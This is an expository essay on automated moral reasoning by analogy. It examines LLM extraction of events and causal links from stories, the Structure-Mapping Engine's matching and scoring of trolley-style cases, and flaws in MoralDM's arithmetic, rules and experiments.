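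A system needs to check that the causal links it extracts make sense. In *Beyond LLMs*, Li, Pan and Pi (2025) have the model propose links between pairs of events, then check whether the later event in each pair would have happened without the earlier one. If so, the model removes the link. It then returns to any event with no links and looks for a cause it may have missed. The test is sensible, but the same model proposes and checks the links, so it can repeat a misreading in both steps. The test also fails when two causes were each sufficient. If two people separately put a lethal dose of poison in the same drink, the victim would still have died if only one of them had done it, so the test wrongly removes the links from both poisonings to the death.

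An extracted event can look right but be wrong. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to divide stories into short event phrases, which a separate program then matches. In the paper's worked example, Johnny works as hard as he can "to finish everything", and his boss offers him a raise. One of the extracted phrases is "Johnny finished everything", but finishing is only his goal in the story, and readers never learn whether he achieved it. In a moral case, the same error would mean recording an attempted poisoning as a murder.

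### Measured accuracy

Recent models are good at finding events. Jung and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to extract 23,355 events from 2,000 stories. Three people checked the events from 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of these events. The model also labelled whether each event changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. On events that all three people accepted, its labels agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.63 to 0.85. However, the acceptance rate does not count events that the model missed. Language models also wrote the stories, which may make them easier to segment than a person's account of a quarrel.

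Results can also depend heavily on the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025) tested models on technical descriptions of how to make zeolites, a type of porous mineral. The measure was F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds. GPT-5-mini's F1 for locating the words that express an event ranged from 11.5% with one prompt to 79.8% with another that included worked examples. A researcher could therefore still tailor the encodings, without writing any of them, by trying several prompts and keeping the one that gives the expected verdicts.

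The standard scores for event extraction, set out in *Extracting Events Like Code* (2025), cover the words for an event, its type, its participants and their roles, but not why it happened. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models identify the links between neighbouring events in short passages from the web. Annotators judged which event came first and whether it caused the other, made it possible or had nothing to do with it. Three models reached an average F1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.56 against the human labels. People also disagreed with one another, but somewhat less, scoring 0.90 and 0.68. For their later analysis, Johnson and colleagues merged causing with making possible. A moral comparison would need to keep them apart, since lending a driver the car is a different act from running someone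 over.

A smaller, specially trained system did less well on news about immigration and gun control. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) reports that the system found 78% of the causal links, with an F1 of 58%, which implies that only about 47% of the links it proposed were correct. That may be accurate enough for spotting broad patterns in thousands of articles, but it is hardly accurate enough for judging one person's conduct.

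Scores for motives are lower still. *MultivationBench* (2026) tests whether models can follow characters' motives through illustrated stories. Grok 4.1 Fast gave exactly the right set of answers to about 32% of questions, and its F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was about 55%. No model answered every question correctly for more than 0.8% of the stories. This measure is strict, because one wrong answer fails the whole story, but a moral verdict can also depend on a single motive.

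Models also have trouble keeping track of what a character knows. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), a model reads a story along with a fact that the character cannot know, and predicts what the character will do next. For instance, someone who doesn't know that a drink is poisoned will probably drink it. People with no training were right 92% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 23 percentage points lower. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Any remaining gap matters a great deal, because what a host knew determines whether serving the poisoned drink was a mistake or murder.

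### What the text leaves out

The facts that decide a moral case are often missing from the text. Consequences are the easiest to supply, since a language model's training text describes enough collisions for it to infer that the bus passengers die. But rules meant to stop the model from inventing facts can interfere with such inferences. If every event needs a supporting quotation, the deaths are left out because the story doesn't state them. If the model may add whatever is "strongly implied", it has to decide how strong the implication must be. Labelling each entry as stated or inferred, as in the example above, at least lets a person review the inferred ones.

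Omissions are harder to extract because there is no event to find. Johnson and colleagues count only events that actually happen, not hypothetical, negated or future ones. That is reasonable for measuring how story-like a web page is, but in the convoy case it would remove both groups of deaths and the order itself. In the fable of the wolf and the crane, it would remove the payment that never came. EA NLU's rule about intervening handles the convoy well, but it covers only what "you" could do about an expected harm, so it would not detect a bystander who could have helped and whom the story mentions only in passing.

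Tomai used explicit rules to infer mental states. In one set of stories, a vice president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment, and the chairman orders him to start it. EA NLU infers that both men expect the harm, because one said it and the other heard it. The rules then assign at least some intention to anyone who is certain of an outcome and still acts or orders the act. They also count the order as some pressure on the vice president, because the chairman has authority over him.

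Rules like these are easy to inspect and dispute. Philosophers disagree about whether foreseeing a result amounts to intending it, and the doctrine of double effect assumes that it does not. Tomai chose the cautious word "some" for this reason. The rules do not account for lying, and they treat a prediction as certain unless the speaker qualifies it. In the original, the vice president bases his prediction on "our investigation report". The simplified version leaves out the report, which is a possible reason to doubt the prediction.

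A language model has no such list of rules, so its guesses about motives are more flexible and harder to examine. *MotiveBench* (2025) describes a question about Samantha, who has strong ties to her community. GPT-4o chose the answer in which she organises a concert to raise money for local causes, reasoning that she wanted to give back. People thought she wanted fame. Neither reading is absurd, and a case library that stored only one would leave no record of the disagreement.

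Grammar also affects which unstated cause a reader infers. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to explain a loud noise in a story with two possible causes. Larger models tended to answer more like people when the wording presented the earlier cause as still under way. But the models named that cause less often than people did when the wording presented it as finished. Simplifying a story's verb tenses could therefore change who seems responsible, even if every event stays the same.

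### How one wrong link reverses a verdict

A correct description of the patio case, in which somebody throws the bomb outside, has three causal links:

```
cause(throw1, bomb1 is away from the nine)
cause(bomb1 is away from the nine, the nine survive)
cause(throw1, guest1 dies)
```

Suppose the extraction adds one more:

```
cause(guest1 dies, the nine survive)
```

This mistake is easy to make because the death and the rescue follow from the same throw and may appear side by side in the text. The extra link makes the death a means of saving the nine. In Blass and Forbus's version of MoralDM, the stored justifications for the two bomb cases differ structurally only in whether the action uses harm as a means. With the extra link, the patio case does use harm as a means, so its closest match in the relevant respect becomes the thrown-guest case, and the verdict changes from throwing the bomb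 to doing nothing.

Under the test that Li and colleagues use, the model should remove this link, because the nine would still have survived if the guest on the patio had not died.

A missing causal link is harder to catch than a false one, because testing the extracted links does not reveal one that was left out. Waldmann and Dieterich's wording of the thrown-guest case, for example, never mentions that the victim's body shields the others. A model that records only explicit causes will therefore omit the link between the victim's body and the rescue, and the death will look like a side effect. A program that follows the doctrine of double effect could then recommend throwing the guest.

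Even a low error rate adds up over a story. If a model got each link right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all the links right in only 59% of stories with five links. Not every error changes a verdict, as the misplaced deaths in the convoy case show. Extracting the same story several times, with different prompts or models, and comparing the verdicts can help find the errors that do. When the verdicts differ, a person can check the links that differ between extractions. But if every model misses the same unstated fact, the verdicts will agree and still be wrong.

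## Matching two stories by their relations

Once a program has two stories as sets of statements, it has to work out which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that the obvious method, counting shared features, works for ordinary likeness but fails for analogy. In one of Gentner's examples, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. Both may also be cylindrical, but the analogy would be no worse if their shapes differed.

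### Structure-mapping theory

Gentner's structure-mapping theory sorts statements by their form. An attribute describes a single thing, as in `yellow(sun)`. A relation connects two or more things, as in `attracts(sun, planet)`. A higher-order relation connects other statements, as when `cause` links the sun's attraction to the planet's orbit. According to the theory, people interpreting an analogy drop the attributes, try to keep the relations, and favour relations that belong to a connected system, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

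Her main example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet. People carry the difference in mass over to the nucleus and the electron, but not the difference in temperature, although the two statements have the same form. Mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a system of relations that includes distance, attraction and orbit. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. A program can therefore select the mass relation without any knowledge of physics, as long as somebody has encoded the connections between the relations.

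A mapping must also be consistent. It must be one-to-one, so that each part of the base has at most one partner in the target, and vice versa. Gentner noted in 1983 that some analogies break this rule, but the program based on her theory enforces it. When two relations match, their arguments must match too. If "the bomb threatens the guests" corresponds to "the train threatens the passengers", then the bomb must correspond to the train and the guests to the passengers.

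The theory also requires matched relations to be identical, so `threaten` can match only `threaten`. If similar relations could match, the theory would have to explain what makes them similar, presumably by comparing their components, then explain what makes the components similar, and so on without end. Gentner assumed instead that similar relations can be broken down into components, some of which are identical.

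### The Structure-Mapping Engine

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program, usually called SME, that implements the theory. One example compares water flow with heat flow. Water runs through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. Heat passes along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube.

```
WATER   cause( greater(pressure(beaker), pressure(vial)),
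               flow(beaker, vial, water, pipe) )
        greater(diameter(beaker), diameter(vial))
        liquid(water)   flat-top(water)

HEAT    greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice))
        flow(coffee, ice, heat, bar)
        liquid(coffee)  flat-top(coffee)
```

The heat description contains no cause. Somebody who understood water but not heat could use the analogy to supply one.

SME starts by proposing local matches, which are pairs of single parts that might correspond. It pairs statements that have the same predicate, then pairs the things in the same positions within them. From the two `flow` statements, it pairs the beaker with the coffee and the water with the heat. Measured quantities don't need identical names, so pressure can match temperature if the relations around them match. In this example SME proposes 14 local matches, some of which conflict. For instance, from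 the `liquid` statements it pairs the water with the coffee instead of the heat.

The program then lists the pairs of things that each local match implies, and rules out any combination that would give one thing two partners. It also removes a match between two relations if their arguments cannot match. It combines the remaining matches into the largest mappings that contain no conflict. Here there are three, the first of which matches the difference in pressure with the difference in temperature, and the flow of water with the flow of heat. The second matches the difference in diameter with the difference in temperature. The third matches only the water with the coffee, because both are liquids with flat tops.

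To score the mappings, SME gives each local match some evidence. Two relations with the same name earn 0.5, with another 0.4 if their arguments could match and 0.3 if they are equally deeply nested. The program combines these amounts so that the total can never exceed 1. For the two `flow` statements, this gives

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.79

Each match then passes 80% of its score down to the matches between its arguments. The match between the pipe and the bar, which appear only in the `flow` statements, receives 0.63. The match between the beaker and the coffee receives 0.93, because they appear in several matched relations. Parts of a large connected system therefore score more than isolated ones, which is how the program implements systematicity. The score of a whole mapping is the sum of its local scores: 6.99 for the pressure mapping, 3.94 for the diameter mapping and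 2.44 for the two liquids.

SME also draws candidate inferences. It looks for statements in the base that are connected to the matched part but have no counterpart in the target, and rewrites them in the target's terms. In the best mapping, this produces the candidate inference that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. If a statement includes an item with no match in the target, SME inserts a placeholder meaning roughly "something like the pipe". It leaves other programs to test whether an inference is true.

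The theory does not dictate the weights. Falkenhainer and colleagues had the impression that the rankings were not very sensitive to them, but had not tested this systematically. They did test the rule that only identical relations can match, by letting any predicate match any other. The number of local matches rose from 14 to 74, and four mappings tied for first place. One resulting inference was that the coffee's being liquid is greater than the ice cube's diameter.

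They also compared SME with people, using sets of short stories. In one story, a hawk called Karla gives some of her feathers to a hunter who has shot at her, and he promises never to attack a hawk again. A second story has the same plot but different characters. A small country offers to sell computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises peace. A third has similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman in return for such a promise and he shoots her anyway. Under SME's rules for analogy, the country story matched Karla's better, scoring 22.4 to the eagle story's 16.8. The eagle story scored higher, by 7.7 to 6.4, under rules that used only attributes and simple relations.

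People also judged the analogous stories to be sounder matches, but the look-alike stories were better at reminding them of the original. SME's rankings agreed with theirs in all five sets of stories, though the sample was small and the researchers wrote the encodings. The distinction matters for moral judgement in this example because the sportsman betrays the eagle while the hunter makes peace with the hawk, so a verdict on one man should not carry over to the other.

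### A faster way to merge

The original SME built every possible mapping. In the worst case, the number of combinations grows factorially, so going from 10 items to 20 multiplies the work by about 670 billion. Long lists of unconnected facts are the hardest, because nothing in them rules out any combination. One comparison of two baseball leagues, encoded as a flat list of players' attributes, was still unfinished after hours. Connected descriptions are much easier. Another problem took 53 minutes at first, but 34 seconds after a researcher organised the same material into a more connected structure.

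Later versions of SME use a greedy method, which Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues explain in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (2017). SME first gathers local matches into consistent groups. It takes the group with the highest score, then keeps adding the next best group that does not conflict with those already chosen until no more fit. It can start again from another group to produce more mappings, but by default it returns at most three, each scoring at least 80% as much as the best one. In the worst case, the running time now grows as *n*² log *n*, where *n* is the number of items in a description, so going from 10 items to 20 multiplies it by about five.

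The greedy method can miss the best answer. Suppose one group scores 10 and conflicts with three smaller groups that score 4 each and are compatible with one another. The program picks the group that scores 10 and never finds the combination that scores 12. Forbus and colleagues had not seen this happen with natural descriptions, but they had seen failures when many large groups conflicted with one another. An early greedy version found the same best mapping as the exhaustive program in 52 of 56 test analogies.

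Speed is unlikely to be the main difficulty with moral dilemmas, since the MoralDM cases that Forbus and colleagues analysed contained 31 relations on average and never more than 46. A more important change for these cases is that SME now always counts both attributes and relations, because people often do not know in advance what kind of likeness they will find. The 1989 version had separate rules for analogy, which ignored most attributes, and for surface likeness. Shared relations still tend to outweigh shared attributes, provided they form a large system, but this can reverse when the encoded system is small.

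### Scoring the bomb cases

In a small example of this, the target is the patio case, in which somebody can throw a bomb out of a restaurant onto the patio. The library holds the thrown-guest case, which looks similar but has the opposite verdict, and the train story, which looks different but has the same verdict. The statements describe what happens if somebody acts.

| | Patio (target) | Thrown guest | Train |
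|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `bomb(bomb1)` | `bomb(bomb2)` | `train(train3)` |
| 2 | `restaurant(place1)` | `restaurant(place2)` | `railway(place3)` |
| 3 | `guest(nine1)` | `guest(nine2)` | `passenger(ten3)` |
| 4 | `guest(one1)` | `guest(one2)` | `passenger(two3)` |
| 5 | `in(bomb1, place1)` | `in(bomb2, place2)` | `on(train3, place3)` |
| 6 | `threaten(bomb1, nine1)` | `threaten(bomb2, nine2)` | `threaten(train3, ten3)` |
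| 7 | `move(person1, bomb1)` | `move(person2, one2)` | `move(employee3, train3)` |
| 8 | `kill(bomb1, one1)` | `kill(bomb2, one2)` | `kill(train3, two3)` |
| 9 | `escape(nine1, bomb1)` | `escape(nine2, bomb2)` | `escape(ten3, train3)` |
| 10 | `cause(7, 8)` | `cause(7, 8)` | `cause(7, 8)` |

The scores below come from a simplified rule, not from SME's own weights. Each matched statement earns one point, plus another each time it is an argument of another matched statement. These extra points stand in for systematicity. Matched with itself, the patio case scores 12, with 10 points for its statements and 2 for the two events inside `cause`.

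The thrown-guest case matches the patio case on lines 1 to 6, 8 and 9. Line 7 cannot be matched, because the bomb on the patio would then correspond to the guest who is thrown, and it already corresponds to the other bomb. Line 10 then cannot be matched either, because one of its arguments has no match. The score is 8, which becomes 8/12 = 0.67 after dividing by the self-match score.

The train story shares none of the setting. It matches on lines 6 to 10 and gains 2 points for the events inside `cause`, for a total of 7 and a score of 7/12 = 0.58. The surface twin scores higher, even though applying the one-to-one rule correctly showed that the two throws move different things.

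What the encoding lacks is an explanation of the rescue. In the patio case and the train story, the larger group escapes because somebody moves the danger:

```
11  cause(7, 9)
```

In the thrown-guest case, the nine escape because a body covers the bomb, so line 11 there would be `cause(cover(one2, bomb2), 9)`. The patio case's self-match rises to 15, with one point for the new statement and two for the events inside it. The train story gains the same three points and reaches 10/15 = 0.67. The thrown-guest case stays at 8 points and its score falls to 8/15 = 0.53, so adding one causal relation makes the train story the closer match instead.

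Dividing by the self-match did not change the order of the two stored cases, because both scores had the same divisor. Blass and Forbus normalise scores this way. Doing so puts long and short targets on the same scale, which helps if a program ignores matches below some threshold. The division does not penalise a stored case for containing extra material, which can become candidate inferences.

The verdict itself could arrive in that form, with the train story supplying the advice to move the bomb. The twin's verdict, that moving the guest is wrong, is harder to transfer. Its nearest equivalent in the patio case is that moving the guest on the patio is wrong, but nobody had proposed moving that guest. A program that stores only the label "do nothing" for the whole case lacks this protection and would copy the wrong answer.

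### The same facts encoded differently

The train story can easily lose its lead when an encoder describes the same cases in other reasonable ways. The table below shows how the scores change.

| Encoding | Thrown guest | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 10 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Lines 1 to 11 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Lines 1 to 11, with `throw` and `divert` instead of `move` | 8/15 = 0.53 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
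| Lines 1 to 10, without the two lines about the place | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Lines 1 to 11, with the action as a named event | 12/15 = 0.80 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Most encoders would write `throw` for the bomb and `divert` for the train. Line 7 then fails because the relations are no longer identical, and so do both causal statements. Conversely, leaving out the restaurant makes the train story win without any explanation of the rescue. An encoder who knew the expected verdict could get it by omitting background details that seemed irrelevant.

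The last row is more surprising, because the encoding contains the same information as the second row. It gives the action a name and lists its features separately:

```
moving(act1)   doneBy(act1, person1)   moved(act1, bomb1)
```

The causal statements then refer to `act1`. When the program compares the two bomb cases, the statements about what was moved don't match, and neither does line 11, because the nine escape for different reasons. But the acts can still correspond, and so can the statements that the act causes a death, so the surface twin is ahead again. This could happen in practice, because the famine convoy encoding that Dehghani and colleagues published for MoralDM names events this way, with the order as one item and the person who gives it in a separate statement.

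SME can relax the rule that matching relations must be identical. Under an option called minimal ascension, two different relations may match if they share a close ancestor in a hierarchy of meanings and a larger matching structure supports the pairing. `Throw` and `divert` might then match as ways of moving something. The hierarchy needs care in moral cases because "murder" and "accidentally kill" could also share a close ancestor.

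Another remedy is to encode the morally relevant difference directly. Blass and Forbus run a few rules before the comparison, one of which works out whether the action uses harm as a means. The resulting statement appears on its own in the thrown-guest case, but in the patio case it is enclosed in a marker showing that the program could not infer it, so the two descriptions have different structures at that point. SME can then use this distinction, but the rule has already found it before the comparison begins.

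### The objection that encoding does the work

These results give some support to Chalmers and colleagues, who objected that programs like SME leave the hard part of analogy to whoever writes the descriptions. The group also makes the stronger claim that perceiving a situation cannot, even in principle, be separated from the rest of thinking. If so, no separate "representation module" could prepare finished descriptions for a program like SME to compare.

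They propose instead to build the description and the mapping together. Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter, finds analogies between short strings of letters. It starts with a sparse description of each string and adds to it while comparing, so its final description of a string depends partly on the other strings in the problem. A moral reasoner of this kind might begin with "somebody throws a bomb" and describe the act as moving a danger only after encountering the train story. That would avoid the failure in the third row of the table.

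Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, agree that people alternate between describing and comparing, but deny that the two processes are therefore inseparable. Their main evidence is PHINEAS, a program that learns physical theories and uses SME as a component. In one example, PHINEAS has a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water but no theory of heat. It finds an earlier case in which flowing liquid evened out two pressures, and uses SME to match the two patterns of change. It then applies the explanation of the earlier case to the brick and works out what is still missing, such as what the heat flows through. The program builds part of its description as a result of the comparison, although SME remains a separate component.

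Forbus and colleagues also reject the charge that SME receives only small descriptions containing preselected relevant facts. Its inputs usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, and some are descriptions that other programs produced for independent purposes. They add that some were much larger than anything Copycat handled. They regard it as realistic that the same facts can produce different matches, because people also describe one situation differently on different occasions. That position is reasonable in psychology but less comforting if the program is supposed to judge somebody's conduct, since the verdict should not depend on whether an encoder wrote `throw` or `move`.

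By 2017 the SME group called tailorability the most serious concern about hand-made examples. Its best answer so far is an experiment with physics problems. The Educational Testing Service, which runs university-level exams for American high-school students, had problems and worked solutions encoded for a program that uses SME. Its staff did not know how the program solved problems, so they could not have shaped the encodings to suit it. The program was still able to apply earlier solutions to new problems in all six ways tested, which included changing the objects involved, adding irrelevant events and combining two problems.

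The moral cases did not receive such an independent test. Forbus and colleagues list 420 comparisons among 41 moral cases, which the group's own language system, EA NLU, encoded with some human help. Outsiders can at least look for signs of tailoring. Neuroscience News' *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy* reported in 2016 that the group was releasing SME's source code and about 5,000 comparisons, some of them from moral decision-making.

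The critics are right that a good match cannot show that the encoding was fair, but the result also depends on the matching rules. In the bomb example, the encoding did not state that the two throws were different. The program identified the difference by applying the one-to-one rule to the statements about who threatened, moved and killed whom. Whether this difference was enough to change the ranking depended on what else the encoder had written down.

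## Drawing a verdict from the matched cases

A system can copy the verdict of a stored case that matches well, but another case may match almost as well and have the opposite verdict, and a general rule may conflict with both. MoralDM settles such conflicts with rules, arithmetic and a vote. Dehghani and colleagues built it to model how people choose, so they count an answer as correct if it matches what participants chose in published experiments.

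The program picks one of two options, usually acting or doing nothing. It first checks the consequences of each option for protected values, then adds up the consequences and works out whether the two totals are close or far apart. Two modules use these results in parallel, one applying rules and the other comparing the dilemma with solved cases. A final step combines their answers.

### Finding protected values

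MoralDM's builders list the protected values in advance, because the program cannot discover what people hold sacred. Each value is a pair of a thing and an event, such as `(SacredValue Person Dying)`. The program traces what each option causes and looks for those pairs. In the famine convoy dilemma, diverting the trucks saves 1,000 people but causes 100 deaths, which match the pair. Doing nothing also matches it, because the 1,000 then die.

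Dehghani's dissertation lists ten such pairs. Several are about death, but others cover the extinction of fish, the loss of forests, factory workers losing their jobs and an army operating in a nature reserve. This odd choice of sacred values makes sense given the test scenarios, which include a threatened fish species, an old-growth forest and a plant whose workers may lose their jobs. Much of the moral knowledge that the tests required was therefore in the program from the start.

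In Dehghani's approach, researchers can change the list for each culture. They would add the protection of nature to model the Menominee, a Native American people who regard nature as sacred, but leave it out for European Americans in the same region.

### Comparing the outcomes

Psychologists have found that people pay less attention to numbers when a protected value is at stake. Someone who thinks it wrong to cause any death may see little difference between causing 100 deaths and causing 1,000. MoralDM imitates this with a coarse scale, adapted from a method that Philippe Dague published in 1993 for engineering problems. A number *k*, which should lie between 0 and 1, sets how coarse the scale is. For two totals *A* and *B*, the program tests three relations:

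```
close to       |A − B| ≤ k × the larger of |A| and |B|
less than      |A| ≤ k × |B|
distant from   |A − B| > k × the larger of |A| and |B|
```

A larger *k* makes the program less sensitive to numbers, because more pairs of totals count as close. The starting value is

k = 1 − |A| / |B|

and the program then adjusts it by a modifier, ε:

ε = k / (1 − k) if k is below ½, and (1 − k) / k otherwise

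If the dilemma involves a protected value, the program adds ε to *k*, which should make the totals count as close. Otherwise it subtracts ε, which should make them count as distant.

*k* also depends on how the harm comes about, but the published accounts disagree about the direction. The main MoralDM paper correctly summarises Waldmann and Dieterich's finding that people are more willing to act when the action moves the threat instead of a victim. But it then wrongly describes the program as less sensitive to numbers when the action moves the threat. The rules in Dehghani's dissertation correctly make the program more sensitive in that case. The disagreement doesn't affect the convoy case because, according to Dehghani and colleagues, its two options have the same causal structure.

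### The convoy arithmetic

The published calculation counts each life saved as +1 and each death as −1. Diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −900. The starting value of *k* is 1 − 900/900 = 0. Dehghani and colleagues give ε as 1. Because a protected value is involved, *k* becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and they report that the totals are close. They say that without a protected value, *k* would have stayed at 0 and the totals would have been distant.

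Two of these steps are wrong. At *k* = 0, the formula for ε gives 0 / (1 − 0) = 0, not 1. Even if ε were 1, the totals would fail the closeness test, because 900 and −900 differ by 1,800 and the limit is 1 × 900. Two totals with opposite signs always differ by more than the larger of them, so no permitted value of *k* could make them close.

The calculation still fails if the minus sign is ignored. The difference between 900 and 900 is 0, so the totals would be close with or without a protected value.

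Other dilemmas have the same problem if acting saves one group at the expense of another and doing nothing does the reverse. The two totals are always equal and opposite, so *k* starts at 0 however many people are in each group.

The two companion papers by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues do not resolve the problem. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* explains the method at greater length but repeats the same figures for the convoy. *MoralDM* uses a different example, in which moving road-safety funds would save 200 lives in one area and lose 50 in another. The totals are 150 and −150, so the same difficulty arises, and the paper refers readers to the other companion paper for the calculation of *k*.

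The main text of Dehghani's dissertation repeats the convoy calculation too, but the program rules in its appendix suggest a solution. They compare two numbers within a single option, the 100 people the order kills and the 1,000 it saves. The starting *k* is then 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9, and ε is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The table shows the result of each reading.

| Numbers compared | Starting *k* | ε | With a protected value | Without one |
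|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and −900, with the printed ε | 0 | 1 | distant | distant |
| 900 and −900, with ε from the formula | 0 | 0 | distant | distant |
| 900 and 900, ignoring the sign | 0 | 0 | close | close |
| 100 and 1,000, ignoring the sign | 0.9 | 0.11 | close (900 ≤ 1,011) | distant (900 > 789) |
| Published result | 0 | 1 | close | distant |

Only the comparison of 100 with 1,000 reproduces both published results. The program probably did something close to this. If so, the software worked but the papers describe it badly. Some doubt remains because the printed rules record the deaths as −100. If the program kept that sign, the difference would be 1,100 and the numbers would be distant. This reading also requires *k* to be slightly above its stated maximum of 1.

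On this reading, a method meant to make the program less sensitive to numbers would make it completely insensitive to them. The starting value of *k* always puts the two numbers exactly on the line between close and distant. Here the difference is 900, and *k* times the larger number is also 900. Any increase in *k* therefore makes the numbers close, and any decrease makes them distant, whatever the numbers are. Even if one death allowed the convoy to save a million people, the protected value would still raise *k* and make the two numbers "close". The adjustment for causal structure in the appendix can at most cancel this increase, which puts the numbers back on the line.

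### The rule module

The rule module has three ways of choosing:

- If the dilemma involves no protected value, it picks the option with the greater total benefit.
- If there is a protected value and the outcomes are distant, it also picks the greater benefit.
- If there is a protected value and the outcomes are not distant, it picks the option that respects the value.

The convoy falls under the last of these, and MoralDM leaves the trucks on their original route. However, neither option respects the value of life, since people die either way. The rule that Dehghani prints gets round this by asking for something simpler:

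```
choose an option if
    it involves a protected value,
    the outcomes are not distant, and
    it is inaction
```

The program's bias toward doing nothing is therefore an assumption rather than a conclusion. Many people do prefer inaction in such cases, and a psychological model may build that in, but it then cannot explain why they prefer it. Under the interpretation of the arithmetic that works, the program would also never use its second way of choosing, because outcomes involving a protected value would never count as distant.

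### Voting among analogues

While the rule module runs, the analogy module uses the Structure Mapping Engine to compare the new dilemma with every solved case. It ignores cases whose normalised similarity score falls below a threshold. It also ignores a case if either the case or the new dilemma has close outcomes and the other has distant ones, because people probably reason differently about the two kinds. Each remaining case counts as one vote for the option its candidate inference supports. The option with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the option whose cases have the higher average similarity.

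In the dissertation's worked example, the closest analogue to the convoy case is a dilemma in which an office uses government money to support a plant with 50 workers, but could move the money to save 500 jobs elsewhere. MoralDM's earlier verdict was to leave the money where it was. The program matches this inaction with leaving the convoy alone, so it recommends doing nothing. The normalised similarity is 0.474, barely above the threshold of 0.45.

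Dehghani chose that threshold by trying values from 0.35 to 0.6 on four scenarios drawn at random from the test set and keeping the value that worked best. At a threshold of 0.5, the program would have rejected the analogy between the convoy and the plant.

Voting keeps the program from relying on one misleading case, but it can also overrule the best match. If one stored case scores 0.80 and recommends acting, while two others each score 0.46 and recommend doing nothing, the two weaker matches win. A library with many variations on one dilemma would in effect give that dilemma several votes, so whoever selects the cases influences the verdict even if every case is encoded fairly.

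### When rules and analogies disagree

If both modules give the same answer, MoralDM reports it. If only one gives an answer, MoralDM uses that one, and if neither does, it makes no decision. In the 2008 papers, MoralDM follows the rules whenever the modules disagree. In Dehghani's dissertation, it follows the analogy if the new dilemma closely resembles its best match, and the rules otherwise.

The change matters because it lets a precedent override a rule. It is also risky because it gives the most weight to close matches, which can mislead, as they do in the two bomb cases.

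MoralDM can store each solved dilemma, along with the reasons for the decision, and use it as a precedent. The rule module has to solve the first case because the library has no cases to compare it with. In the first experiment, the researchers added only correct decisions to the library. Outside an experiment, nobody would filter out the wrong ones, so the program could copy its own mistakes.

### Three experiments

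The first experiment used eight scenarios, four from Waldmann and Dieterich and four, including the convoy, from Ritov and Baron's study of protected values. MoralDM matched the participants on all eight. The rules were right every time, while analogy failed on three. It failed on the first scenario because the library was empty, and on two others because their causal structures were too different from those of the stored cases. In one of those two, a torpedo is about to kill six soldiers, and destroying it will kill three others.

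The second experiment used all 12 of Ritov and Baron's scenarios.

| Experiment | Scenarios | Rules correct | Analogy correct | MoralDM correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Second | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

Here the rules gave no answer in four scenarios. In one, about Israeli settlements, the program had no rule for inferring that many Israelis regard the land as sacred. Analogy gave the right answer in three of the four by drawing on similar cases, such as one about saving a nature preserve. This is the best evidence in the study that precedents can make up for a missing rule. But it required a well-stocked library of cases. Dehghani and colleagues explain in *MoralDM* that the program could compare each scenario with the 11 others, all already solved.

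The third experiment tested the analogy module alone, with libraries of different sizes. The researchers made all 254 possible libraries of one to seven cases from the first experiment's eight scenarios, and tested the module with each library on the scenarios it left out. As the libraries grew, the share of correct answers rose steadily and the module less often failed to give an answer. Wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

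That result is not very reassuring, because a real increase in errors would be hard to detect with so little data. All 254 libraries reuse the same eight scenarios, and there are only eight ways to leave one out, so the 25% for the largest libraries amounts to two mistakes in eight tests. In the experiment, a larger library made the module answer more often, but there is no sign that it made a wrong answer less likely.

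### What matching the majority shows

Across the first two experiments, MoralDM matched the majority on 15 of 16 different scenarios (four appeared in both experiments). Dehghani and colleagues had picked scenarios in which people reject the option with the greater total benefit. Only one of MoralDM's rules can reject that option, and it always selects inaction. Because the rules were right on all eight scenarios in the first experiment, a program that always answered "do nothing" should also have been right on all eight. The reported significance test (p < 0.005) shows only that MoralDM did better than random guessing.

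It is not entirely clear what the program had to decide in the four scenarios from Waldmann and Dieterich. The companion paper *MoralDM* describes participants as choosing between the two versions of each story, such as the two bomb cases, although each student rated only one. Someone could also prefer the patio version to the guest version and still think that nobody should throw anything. But under this description too, a single fixed preference for moving threats instead of victims would give the right answer in all four scenarios.

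All the test scenarios also involved protected values, so the experiments did not show whether MoralDM correctly switches to adding up benefits when no such value is at stake, which is half of what the program is meant to do. A single verdict also doesn't reflect how divided people were. In the convoy dilemma, 63% of the original participants refused to divert the trucks, but the program would give the same answer if 99% had refused.

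A later test in Iran shows how much the verdict depends on who answers. Dehghani gave Ritov and Baron's four scenarios from the first experiment to 270 students there. Two thirds of them regarded human life as sacred. MoralDM's rules predicted that this group would not divert the convoy, but 79% of them chose to. Many explained that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified.

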